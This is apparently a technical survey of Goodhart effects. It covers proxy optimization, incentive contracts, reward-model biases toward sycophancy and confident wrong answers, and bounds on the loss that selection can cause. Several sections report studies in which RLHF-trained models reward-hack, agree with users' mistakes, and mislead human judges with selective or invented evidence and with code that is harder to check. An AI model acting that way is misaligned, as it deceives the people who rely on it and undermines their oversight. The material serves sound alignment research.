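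The worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The budget limits the sum of the squares of the four amounts to 100. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy measures.

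The loss in this example is limited, however. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The allocation that maximises the proxy gives 7.07 to each measured attribute and nothing to the others, for a total of 14.1. Making the unmeasured attributes negative would free no budget, since the square of a negative amount is also positive. The system therefore does harm only if the total started above 14.1.

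### How bad the floor is

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes this dependence on floors a central criticism of the theorem. The theorem shows that optimizing a proxy would be disastrous if some floor were low enough, but it doesn't show that any actual floor is that low. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimizing the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers true value if x and y both started at 3, but raises it slightly if both started at 2.

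In another respect, Neth finds compactness too demanding. It rules out any true value with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even when there is one. The school example shows this if true value is the product s₁s₂ rather than the sum of the logarithms. The product ranks all the splits in the same order but cannot fall below zero. Its average is 16.7 over all schools and 0.5 in the top 1%, so strong selection still removes nearly all the true value.

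Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present state. *Actual Balance* requires that some missing attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, if optimization settles at a state, that state is worse than the starting one.

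Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can judge whether it holds without measuring true value numerically. They need only ask whether they would accept the complete loss of some unmeasured good in return for any amount of the measured goods that the budget allows. For many goods the answer is plainly no. Like Theorem 2, though, the argument shows only where optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins.

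A proxy may also include every attribute and still be wrong, for instance by giving them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to harmful proxies that depend on every attribute. It also considers a finite set of states in which people's valuations differ but none is perfect. In that setting, a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state cannot rule out a proxy whose optimization leads to the worst outcome.

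The paper's example is a railway junction with four possible settings. The proxy values three of them correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so all of its error falls on the worst option. The theorem shows that such a proxy could pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

### Holding back or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, all under the compactness assumption. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute missing from the proxy. If the proxy equals true value when those attributes are held at their current levels, every gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. But a school that already uses all ten units could then change nothing, since more time for tested skills would have to come from untested ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard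 to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a lot of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. The robot is therefore assumed to be efficient, meaning that it makes no larger changes than its gain in score requires. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small efficient step that raises the score also raises true value.

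In the school example, this means rewarding tested skills while s₁ is below 5 and stopping or switching the reward before s₁ rises above 5. The person has to act quickly enough to keep up with the robot. Flo, who summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when every change is reversible.

Combining the two methods leads to the best state the budget allows. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Suppose a school divides twelve units among three subjects as 1, 4 and 7, and its true value is the sum of the three logarithms. The proxy then covers the first and third subjects, which share eight units. Optimizing it gives them four each, which produces the best split of 4, 4 and 4.

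Neth doubts that people could use this method where they most need it. The proxy may have to include any of the attributes at some point, so all of them must be measurable, and finding the sensitivities requires knowledge of true value. Anyone with that much information has little reason to use a proxy. Neth suggests the more modest rule of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears late or has several possible causes.

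Another option is to limit what the robot can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even when people can convey only a little information about what they want, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A school that starts at s₁ = 2 and can move at most three units never gets past the peak, but it is hard to know in advance that the limit should be three.

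### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment long before it came up in AI. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions to contracts between people, which also usually leave things out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) present the standard economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they discuss a controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach what the tests cover.

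Let effort 1 go into tested skills and effort 2 into skills that no test can measure. An extra unit of each is worth B₁ and B₂ to the school. Let C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ be the second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, R the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² the variance of the noise in the test. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance is

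p = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + Rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that an extra unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and the ratio is 0.4, the numerator is only 0.2, so the best rate of pay is only a fifth of what tested skills are worth, even if the test is noiseless. At a ratio of 0.6, the numerator is negative, and the school would do better to penalize high scores than to reward them. A more precise test reduces σ² but does not change the numerator. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate of pay is higher than B₁ alone would justify.

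Holmstrom and Milgrom also find cases where any bonus does harm. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without these qualities, and the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how that work is divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes. Even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of the work into finishing on time. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

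The theory fits some patterns of pay. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to look after it. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect that value. This evidence is only suggestive, because owners and employees also differ in other ways.

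In 2002, the economist George Baker described distorted performance measures geometrically. Let v list how much each of an agent's actions adds to true value, and let u list how much each adds to the measure. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the cost of the actions is half the sum of their squares, the best rate of pay is

(v · u) / |u|² = (|v| / |u|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The resulting surplus is cos²θ times what a perfect measure would achieve. If the actions vary independently and equally across a population, cos θ is simply the correlation between U and V. The rate of pay is then negative in the same cases where selection on the proxy does harm in the jointly normal model, including the earlier feature model.

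This version has no shared budget, because doing more of one action does not make another harder. An agent paid for only one of two useful tasks neglects the other but takes nothing away from it. A measure then causes harm only if it rewards something damaging, whereas with a shared budget, rewarding something good can also cause harm.

### Whether everything has to be a trade-off

Readers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper have objected that the budget assumption rules out improvements that require no sacrifice. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could move to the bed and be better off in every way. A better design or a negotiated peace can benefit everyone involved. Defenders reply that resources are always limited, and that even computation uses energy. But limited resources do not imply that every gain requires a loss elsewhere.

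The model allows some improvement without a loss elsewhere, because the starting state need not use the whole budget. Suppose a school spends one unit of time on tested skills and four on everything else, and wastes the other five. An efficient robot would first put the wasted time into tested skills, which raises true value from 1.39 to 3.18. It would then start taking time from untested subjects, so the efficiency gain delays the harm but doesn't prevent it.

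A larger budget does not prevent it either. With a thousand units of time instead of ten, the average true value over all schools rises from 2.6 to 11.8, and the average in the top 1% rises from −1.0 to 8.2. Every selected group has a higher average than before, but the top 1% still averages 3.6 less than schools chosen at random. Someone comparing the present with the past could easily credit the proxy with an improvement that came from the larger budget.

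A more serious restriction is that the cost function increases in every attribute. Giving up some of one attribute therefore always frees resources for another, which is false when the measured attribute depends on the unmeasured one. Students who never discuss or write anything may do worse on tests too. Suppose that the score is 0.8 ln s₁ + 0.2 ln s₂. The score is highest at s₁ = 8, where true value is 2.77, so even the strongest selection does slightly better than a random draw. If the weight on s₂ is only 0.05, the strongest selection does worse than a random draw by about 1.05, but the loss is now limited. The two do equally well when the weight is about 0.16.

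This kind of protection can take time to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention factory workers paid by the piece who neglect the machines they share. Worn machines eventually reduce output, so a count over several years would partly reflect the neglect, but a weekly count would mostly miss it. The workers with the highest weekly output could be doing the most damage.

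## Approval that rewards confident wrong answers

Many people who rate an answer don't check it, so they can approve of answers that contain mistakes. Their ratings, and the scores of a reward model trained on such ratings, depend partly on whether the answer is right and partly on how convincing it is. If the most convincing answers are often wrong, selecting strongly for approval lowers accuracy, even when right answers get higher ratings on average.

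### Persuasive wrong answers

Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average true value of a group of answers is its accuracy. Suppose 80% of a language model's answers are right, and the approval scores of these right answers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the wrong answers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. They are more spread out because some wrong answers are obviously bad and others are very persuasive.

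The error averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with V. By ordinary tests, the score is a fair proxy, since its correlation with correctness is 0.30 and a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 67% of the time. The last column of the table shows the same selected fraction after shuffling.

| Approval score above | Selected fraction | Accuracy | Accuracy, errors shuffled |
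|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 87% | 91% |
| 2 | 16% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.56% | 19% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 2% | 95% |

A threshold of 1 helps, a threshold of 2 makes no difference, and anything higher does harm. To score above 5, a wrong answer needs an error 2.5 standard deviations above average, which about one in 160 has, while a right answer needs an error four standard deviations above average, which only one in 32,000 has. If the errors were shuffled among the answers and the threshold stayed at 5, about 94% of the answers above it would be right.

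Here, best-of-N accuracy peaks at 85.5% when N = 2, then falls to 78% at N = 10, 42% at N = 100 and 5% at N = 1,000. The rough formula from Yano and colleagues gives a crossover at N = 1.6, which is about right in this case.

Power-law errors lead to a milder result. Suppose that errors have tail index 3 in both groups but are twice as large for wrong answers. A wrong answer is then 2³ = 8 times as likely as a right one to have an extreme error, and accuracy under strong selection tends to

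0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 8) = 33%.

After shuffling, accuracy tends to 80%, the same as for a random draw. With normal errors, accuracy tends to zero without shuffling and to 100% with it, so selection lowers or raises accuracy less when the tail is heavier.

### Training on approval

Training a model on approval makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, rather than applying a cutoff. The usual objective is the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. A larger β means stronger optimization. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βU), where U is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Real training only approximates this.

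*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives exact formulas for how such training changes the frequency of any behavior. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. For one prompt, let A be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in frequency = Cov(A, e^(βU)) / E[e^(βU)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. For best-of-N, let q be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given one. If ties are negligible,

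change in frequency = N Cov(A, q^(N−1)).

Both formulas have the same form as the passing-probability identity, with a weight in place of the chance of passing. In the best-of-N formula, the weight q^(N−1) averages 1/N, so multiplying by N is the same as dividing by the average weight. If A marks right answers instead of sycophantic ones, the formulas give the true gain.

When β is small, e^(βU) is close to 1 + βU, and the change is approximately

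β p(1 − p) × (average score with the behavior − average score without it),

where p is the starting frequency. Weak training therefore makes a behavior more common if answers that show it score higher on average. This is the mean-gap condition. The paper also proves a version for many prompts, in which the covariance between behavior and score, averaged over the prompts, has to be positive.

The condition can fail when β is large, because the average of e^(βU) then depends mostly on the highest scores. In the 80/20 model, this average is exp(β + β²/2) for right answers and exp(2β²) for wrong ones. Right answers score higher on average, so weak training raises accuracy, to a peak of 82.5% at β = 1/3. But accuracy is back to 80% at β = 2/3, and it falls to 71% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2. The gap between the average scores correctly predicts that accuracy rises at first, but not where it starts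 to fall.

An appendix to the paper gives a simpler example with three possible scores. In a harmful version of it, half of a model's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user's mistake, and of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10, for an average of 0.1. Best-of-N reduces the rate of agreement from 50% to 5% at N = 10, but the one answer in 200 that scores 10 brings the rate back to 50% at an N of about 138 and raises it to 99% at N = 1,000.

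Because of the factor p(1 − p), the paper concludes that a model is nearly immune to this amplification if it is confident in its own knowledge and so almost never agrees with a mistake. That is reasonable for weak training but less so for strong training. Even if only 1% of the answers in the 80/20 model were wrong initially, accuracy would fall from 99% to 64% at β = 2.

If U has a power-law upper tail, the average of e^(βU) is infinite for every positive β, so the training formula has no solution. Kwa and colleagues found that the penalty gives no protection in this case. The best-of-N formula still works because it uses only the ranks of the scores.

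### When true reward turns only once

In the 80/20 model, the average true reward under best-of-N has a single peak as N grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask when this happens in general. They replace each proxy score with its rank, a number u between 0 and 1, so that best-of-N selects rank u with density N u^(N−1). They prove (Theorem 1) that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward must follow one of four patterns as N grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline.

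The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that answers at rank u have an average true reward of

u − 2u² + 1.125u³,

which is never negative. Under best-of-N, the average is 0.1146 at N = 1, rises to 0.1167 at N = 2, falls to 0.1069 at N = 7 and then climbs towards 0.125. It turns twice. The proof relies on a rule that limits how many times an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed. In the proof, that function itself changes with N.

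A narrower version holds for best-of-N. If the average true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, it also changes direction at most once as N grows. For any level c, averaging with the weights N u^(N−1), where u is the position in the ranking from 0 to 1, cannot make the average true reward cross c more often as N grows than it does along the ranking. A second peak would require extra crossings, so it cannot appear if the ranking has only one.

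The 80/20 model meets this condition. Answers with very low scores are almost all wrong. Accuracy rises to 90% among answers that score about 1.3, then falls to 50% at a score of 3.8 and towards zero beyond that. The example with two turns does not meet it, because its true reward rises, falls and rises again along the ranking. The second rise that El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspected for log-normal errors would also require true reward to change direction more than once along the ranking.

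With a single peak, someone who has a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores can search for the best N without worrying that a better one lies beyond a dip. Khalaf and his co-authors provide an algorithm for this. Performance at very large N depends on the top end of the ranking. If true reward is falling as the rank approaches 1, large values of N eventually do worse than somewhat smaller ones.

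In one experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a small language model, Pythia 1.4B, and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to this proxy score for most answers, but made it fall as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring ones. True reward under best-of-N rose and then collapsed as N grew. When the proxy and true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. This demonstrates the effect of dependence among the highest scores, but the experimenters created that dependence themselves.

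In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped, and used a larger reward model's scores as the true value. Each small model then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, enough for the results to cover the highest scores. With some small models, true value rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With others, selection lowered true value throughout, so the best policy was not to select at all. Only this second pattern rules out error that is independent of true value. The main limitation is that the "true" reward also comes from a model, which may misjudge some kinds of answers.

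### How comparisons create a reward for agreement

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that if P is the chance that one answer beats another, their scores differ by

ln(P / (1 − P)),

the log-odds of a win. An answer that wins 60% of the time scores 0.4 points more than its opponent, and one that wins 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 points more.

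When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some answers agree with the user and others correct the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is unlimited data, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs with one answer of each kind. Comparisons between two answers of the same kind don't affect this difference.

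Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.02), and so is the gap in average score, because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

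The same scale can give wrong answers very high scores. A wrong answer that persuades nearly everyone scores far above one that persuades a small majority, and a reward model that learned the preferences perfectly would reproduce the difference. If some agreeing answers are this persuasive while the rest are poor, corrections can score higher on average even though agreeing answers get the highest scores.

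People's choices don't always fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. The paper therefore also gives a bound for imperfect fits. If every mixed comparison, both in the data and in the fitted model, has a win probability between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, then the gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the deduction is 0.33, so the bound guarantees a reward for agreement only if its average log-odds are above 0.33, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%.

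Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief in question. Whatever the reason, raters can reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, so collecting prompts with a balance of opinions would not remove the preference.

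### Testing reward models for agreement

The paper's experiments use factual questions from a public test of sycophancy. In one set-up, the user adds a hesitant suggestion such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers by telling the model to support the user's view and 64 by telling it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

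Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the average favored correction on most of them. The share favoring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. These figures measure only an average bias. With 64 answers of each type, the sample would probably not include an unusually persuasive answer that turns up once in a thousand. Because the split is even, the sample also can't show how often a model agrees without being told to.

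The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. The paper acknowledges that a reward model could prefer the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers, and it did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contains a real mistake. For example, one asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

A follow-up test examined answers closer to the highest scores. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the average gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, the agreement rate rose on prompts where the average favored agreement and fell on the others. In the first group, the chosen answers were sycophantic more often than random ones, which is evidence of dependence near the top of the ranking. The direction matched the average gap in both groups, so the test did not find a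 reversal like the one in the 80/20 model. The two effects partly cancel, and best-of-N could still reduce agreement overall. After reinforcement learning, however, the same model agreed with users more often than before. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would prevent such an increase.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one at the top of a public leaderboard. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also tried removing the part of a model's internal representation that corresponds to agreement, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing useful agreement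 or causing other problems. The wrong-suggestion test compares a small set of prepared answers, so it too measures an average bias.

### Confident wording

In another test, Fein and co-workers gave reward models the same answers with two different openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Hedging a right answer made the models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a plainly stated wrong one. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones.

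On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard model, rated an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one almost three quarters of the time. When both answers were wrong, it rated the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time, so it rewarded confidence even in wrong answers.

Whether this bias makes selection harmful depends on which answers sound confident. If right and wrong answers were hedged equally often, the credit for confidence would be independent of correctness and could not cause a loss. If right answers were hedged more often, wrong answers would get most of the credit.

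Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, recorded how often language models hedge when nobody asks about their confidence. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as the name of the person in question. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, but hedges were still more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). A penalty for hedging would therefore help slightly on these answers, since discarding every hedged one would raise accuracy from about 56% to 60%.

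Confident wording is thus a weak sign of a right answer in this sample, which is the opposite of negative dependence. But Sadi and colleagues report figures for all the answers and did not measure approval, so we can't tell from their data what the most convincing answers are like. Training could also weaken the sign. If a model learns to drop its hedges, its score rises on right and wrong answers alike, and its wording no longer helps distinguish them.

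Here too, the result depends on how true value, V, is defined. If V measures only correctness, adding "I'm not sure" to a wrong answer leaves V unchanged. If V also includes the harm of misleading a reader, the hedged answer has a higher V than the plain one. Confidence in a wrong answer then raises the score and lowers V, as padding does in the essay example.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging by deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal representation, but they could not do the same for agreement. They tested best-of-N only for answer length, where deleting the direction for length raised accuracy on mathematics questions from 62.1% to 62.8% when each reward model chose among 64 answers. They have no such result for confidence, so the evidence so far shows only that reward models favor confident wrong answers on average. Gui and colleagues found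 losses among the highest-scoring answers, which is direct evidence about the top of the ranking, but those answers were computer programs, which do not hedge.

### What people approve

People's approval can go wrong in the same way as a reward model's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 student programmers judging programs had ten minutes for each.

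Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version. The corresponding rise for programs was 18.3 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

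The proxy rose while the true value stayed about the same, a result that alone would be compatible with independent error. But approval of wrong answers also rose, which shows that training changed the population of answers. Someone who later chose among the new answers by how convincing they were would face larger errors on the wrong ones than before.

The programming experiment also shows how training can differ from selection. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. A correct program passes every test, so its error is always zero, whereas a wrong program that passes has an error of 1. Error is therefore negatively correlated with correctness. Selecting the programs that pass could still never lower accuracy, because the correct ones always pass, and the identity gives a gain of at least zero. Training, however, can change which programs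 the model writes, including by making it write more wrong programs that pass. Wen and colleagues measured the result of training, not the distribution of scores beforehand, so their results do not show which answers initially had the highest scores.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied the wording directly in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system tried to place it. Participants saw the system's message, but most groups did not see the board. Participants said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as ask for an explanation. About 36% of the moves were right.

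Four groups of about 42 people each saw a different type of message. The first group saw the system's original messages, and the second saw the same messages with an exact description of the chosen piece. The other two groups saw the messages with descriptions, but some also expressed doubt. For one of these groups, the researchers used the true answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added doubt where the model's stated beliefs were most uncertain. The last column of the table combines the acceptance rates with the 36% of moves that were right.

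| Message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | Accepted moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% | 37% |
| With description | 57% | 79% | 44% |
| With description, doubts placed using the true answers | 36% | 74% | 54% |
| With description, doubts placed using the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 41% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often, so their approval was worthless as a proxy. It was not harmful, since no group's accepted moves were worse than a random selection. But Poelitz and colleagues measured average acceptance, so the experiment does not test what would happen if someone kept only the messages that convinced people most.

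Well-placed doubts did much better than doubts based on the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors. The researchers used that uncertainty to mark 42 moves as doubtful. Of these, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People accepted the other 13 moves, which were right, 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the same descriptions without the doubt. A model that expressed its uncertainty in this way would lose approval on many of its right answers too.

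## What can be guaranteed when the form of the dependence is unknown

The earlier examples all specify how value and error depend on each other, which a real chooser seldom knows. People who have discussed the independent-error theorems disagree about what anyone can conclude without that knowledge. But a chooser who knows how well the proxy correlates with true value before selection can put a limit on the possible loss, and can sometimes guarantee a gain if selection is mild.

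### The dispute over independence

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues began as a series of blog posts. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas (2023) applied them to plans for making AI systems safe, where V is a plan's quality and U is a human's rating of it.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, praised its use of mathematics but found it implausible that a proxy's error is independent of true value. The reviewer argued that a proxy tracks true value in the ordinary domain that led people to choose it, but elsewhere may be unrelated to true value or even anticorrelated with it. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber people. An expert's rating of a plan is informative until the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

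Another commenter objected to the advice in Thomas's post, which was that anyone who relies on ratings should have at least one of three things: light-tailed errors, a reason why training differs from selection, or a reason to expect the dependence to help. The commenter thought independence was a bad assumption, which left only the last two, and called this "almost a null advice".

The post conceded that value and error would not be independent. Complicated plans probably vary more in value and are harder to rate, although some very good plans, such as formal proofs, may be easy to check.

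In the discussion, one author defended independence as a reasonable toy model. Some features of a plan raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. The author expected that a feature that produces a very high undeserved rating would be specialized for that purpose, and so would have little effect on the plan's quality either way. The author was less confident that whatever makes a plan extremely good has little effect on the error.

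In the feature model, where V = q − kf and U = q + mf, this reply amounts to the claim that k is close to zero, which is plausible for an optimistic tone. But when f has a heavy tail, even a small k can eventually produce a large loss. A feature with no effect on quality can also be more common in bad plans, if people with weak plans have more reason to rely on tone.

Under a later post, a commenter asked what happens when value and error both have heavy tails. A co-author replied that almost any outcome is possible without an assumption about their joint distribution, and that the result depends mostly on how good the options with extremely high error are. The commenter concluded that without independence one can predict effectively nothing. That is nearly right if one knows only the separate distributions of V and X, but someone who also knows the correlation between proxy and value, and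 how hard the selection is, can rule out a great deal.

### A bound from correlation and strength of selection

Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages over all options, so that both have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r now stand for their correlation, which we assume is positive, and split true value into two parts:

V = rU + √(1 − r²) W.

Here W has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U, but it can otherwise depend on U in any way. For example, W may be very low exactly where U is highest.

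Selection, best-of-N and training all change how often each option turns up. Let L be an option's new frequency divided by its old one. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the original population, so it is zero if nothing changes and grows quickly if a few options become much more common. For a selected fraction s, L is 1/s for the selected options and 0 for the rest, which gives

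χ² = 1/s − 1.

This is 9 for the top 10% and 99 for the top 1%.

Write ΔU, ΔV and ΔW for the changes in the averages. The split gives ΔV = rΔU + √(1 − r²) ΔW, and ΔW is the average of (L − 1)W over the original population. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product cannot exceed, in absolute value, the product of the two root-mean-squares. These are √χ² and 1, so ΔW is at least −√χ². Therefore

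ΔV ≥ rΔU − √(1 − r²) √χ².

The inequality holds for any form of dependence, provided the variances are finite and no new options appear. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy is normal. Keeping the top 10% raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations, so true value rises by at least 1.58 − 1.31 = 0.27. Keeping the top 1% raises the average score by 2.665, but the lower bound on the change in true value is then 2.40 − 4.34 = −1.94, so a loss of up to 1.94 cannot be ruled out.

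Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a closely related theorem for reinforcement learning:

ΔV ≥ (1/r) (ΔU − √(1 − r²) √χ²).

The same argument gives this version if we split the proxy into a multiple of V and a remainder, rather than splitting V. Despite the factor 1/r, a lower correlation never improves the bound, because ΔU cannot exceed √χ².

Neither inequality is as tight as possible. Some of the change in frequencies goes into raising U, and that part cannot also lower W, because U and W are uncorrelated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the exact worst case, which replaces χ² by χ² − (ΔU)²:

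ΔV ≥ rΔU − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (ΔU)²).

The table compares the three bounds for a normal proxy with r = 0.9. The last column shows the smallest correlation that guarantees a gain.

| Selected fraction | Gain if jointly normal | Simple inequality | Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
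| 1% | 2.40 | −1.94 | −1.86 | −1.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | −10.75 | −11.57 | −10.67 | 0.994 |

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues differs in value from the exact bound but always has the same sign, since both are positive when (ΔU)² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². Their theorem is therefore as good as the exact result for determining whether selection can do harm. At r = 0.9, a gain is guaranteed until the chooser keeps fewer than about 4% of the options. For best-of-N, where χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), a gain is guaranteed until N is about 57.

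No correlation below 1 between the proxy and true value guarantees a gain at every strength of selection. As the selected fraction s shrinks, the average score on a normally distributed proxy rises only about as fast as √(2 ln(1/s)), while the possible loss grows like 1/√s.

### What the worst case looks like

In the most damaging population for the top 1% and r = 0.9, true value follows the score almost perfectly over the lowest 99% of options, as V = 1.02U + 0.05. At the cutoff, true value drops by 4.55, from 2.42 to −2.13, and then rises with the score again. The top 1% have an average true value of −1.78. This resembles the reviewer's worry about different domains, where a proxy is excellent up to a score that only bad options can reach.

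Such a population is the worst case for only one cutoff. Keeping the top 10% of it would yield a gain of 1.38. It would also be easy to detect, because a random sample of 500 options would include about five from beyond the drop, all of them far worse than expected from their scores. Checking the true value of a few top-scoring options can therefore be more informative than estimating r more precisely.

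Knowing the distribution of V also puts a lower limit on the average V of the selected options, because the selected 0.1% cannot be worse than the worst 0.1% of all options, however value and error are related. If V is normal, that limit is −3.37, so the figure of −10.67 in the table is impossible.

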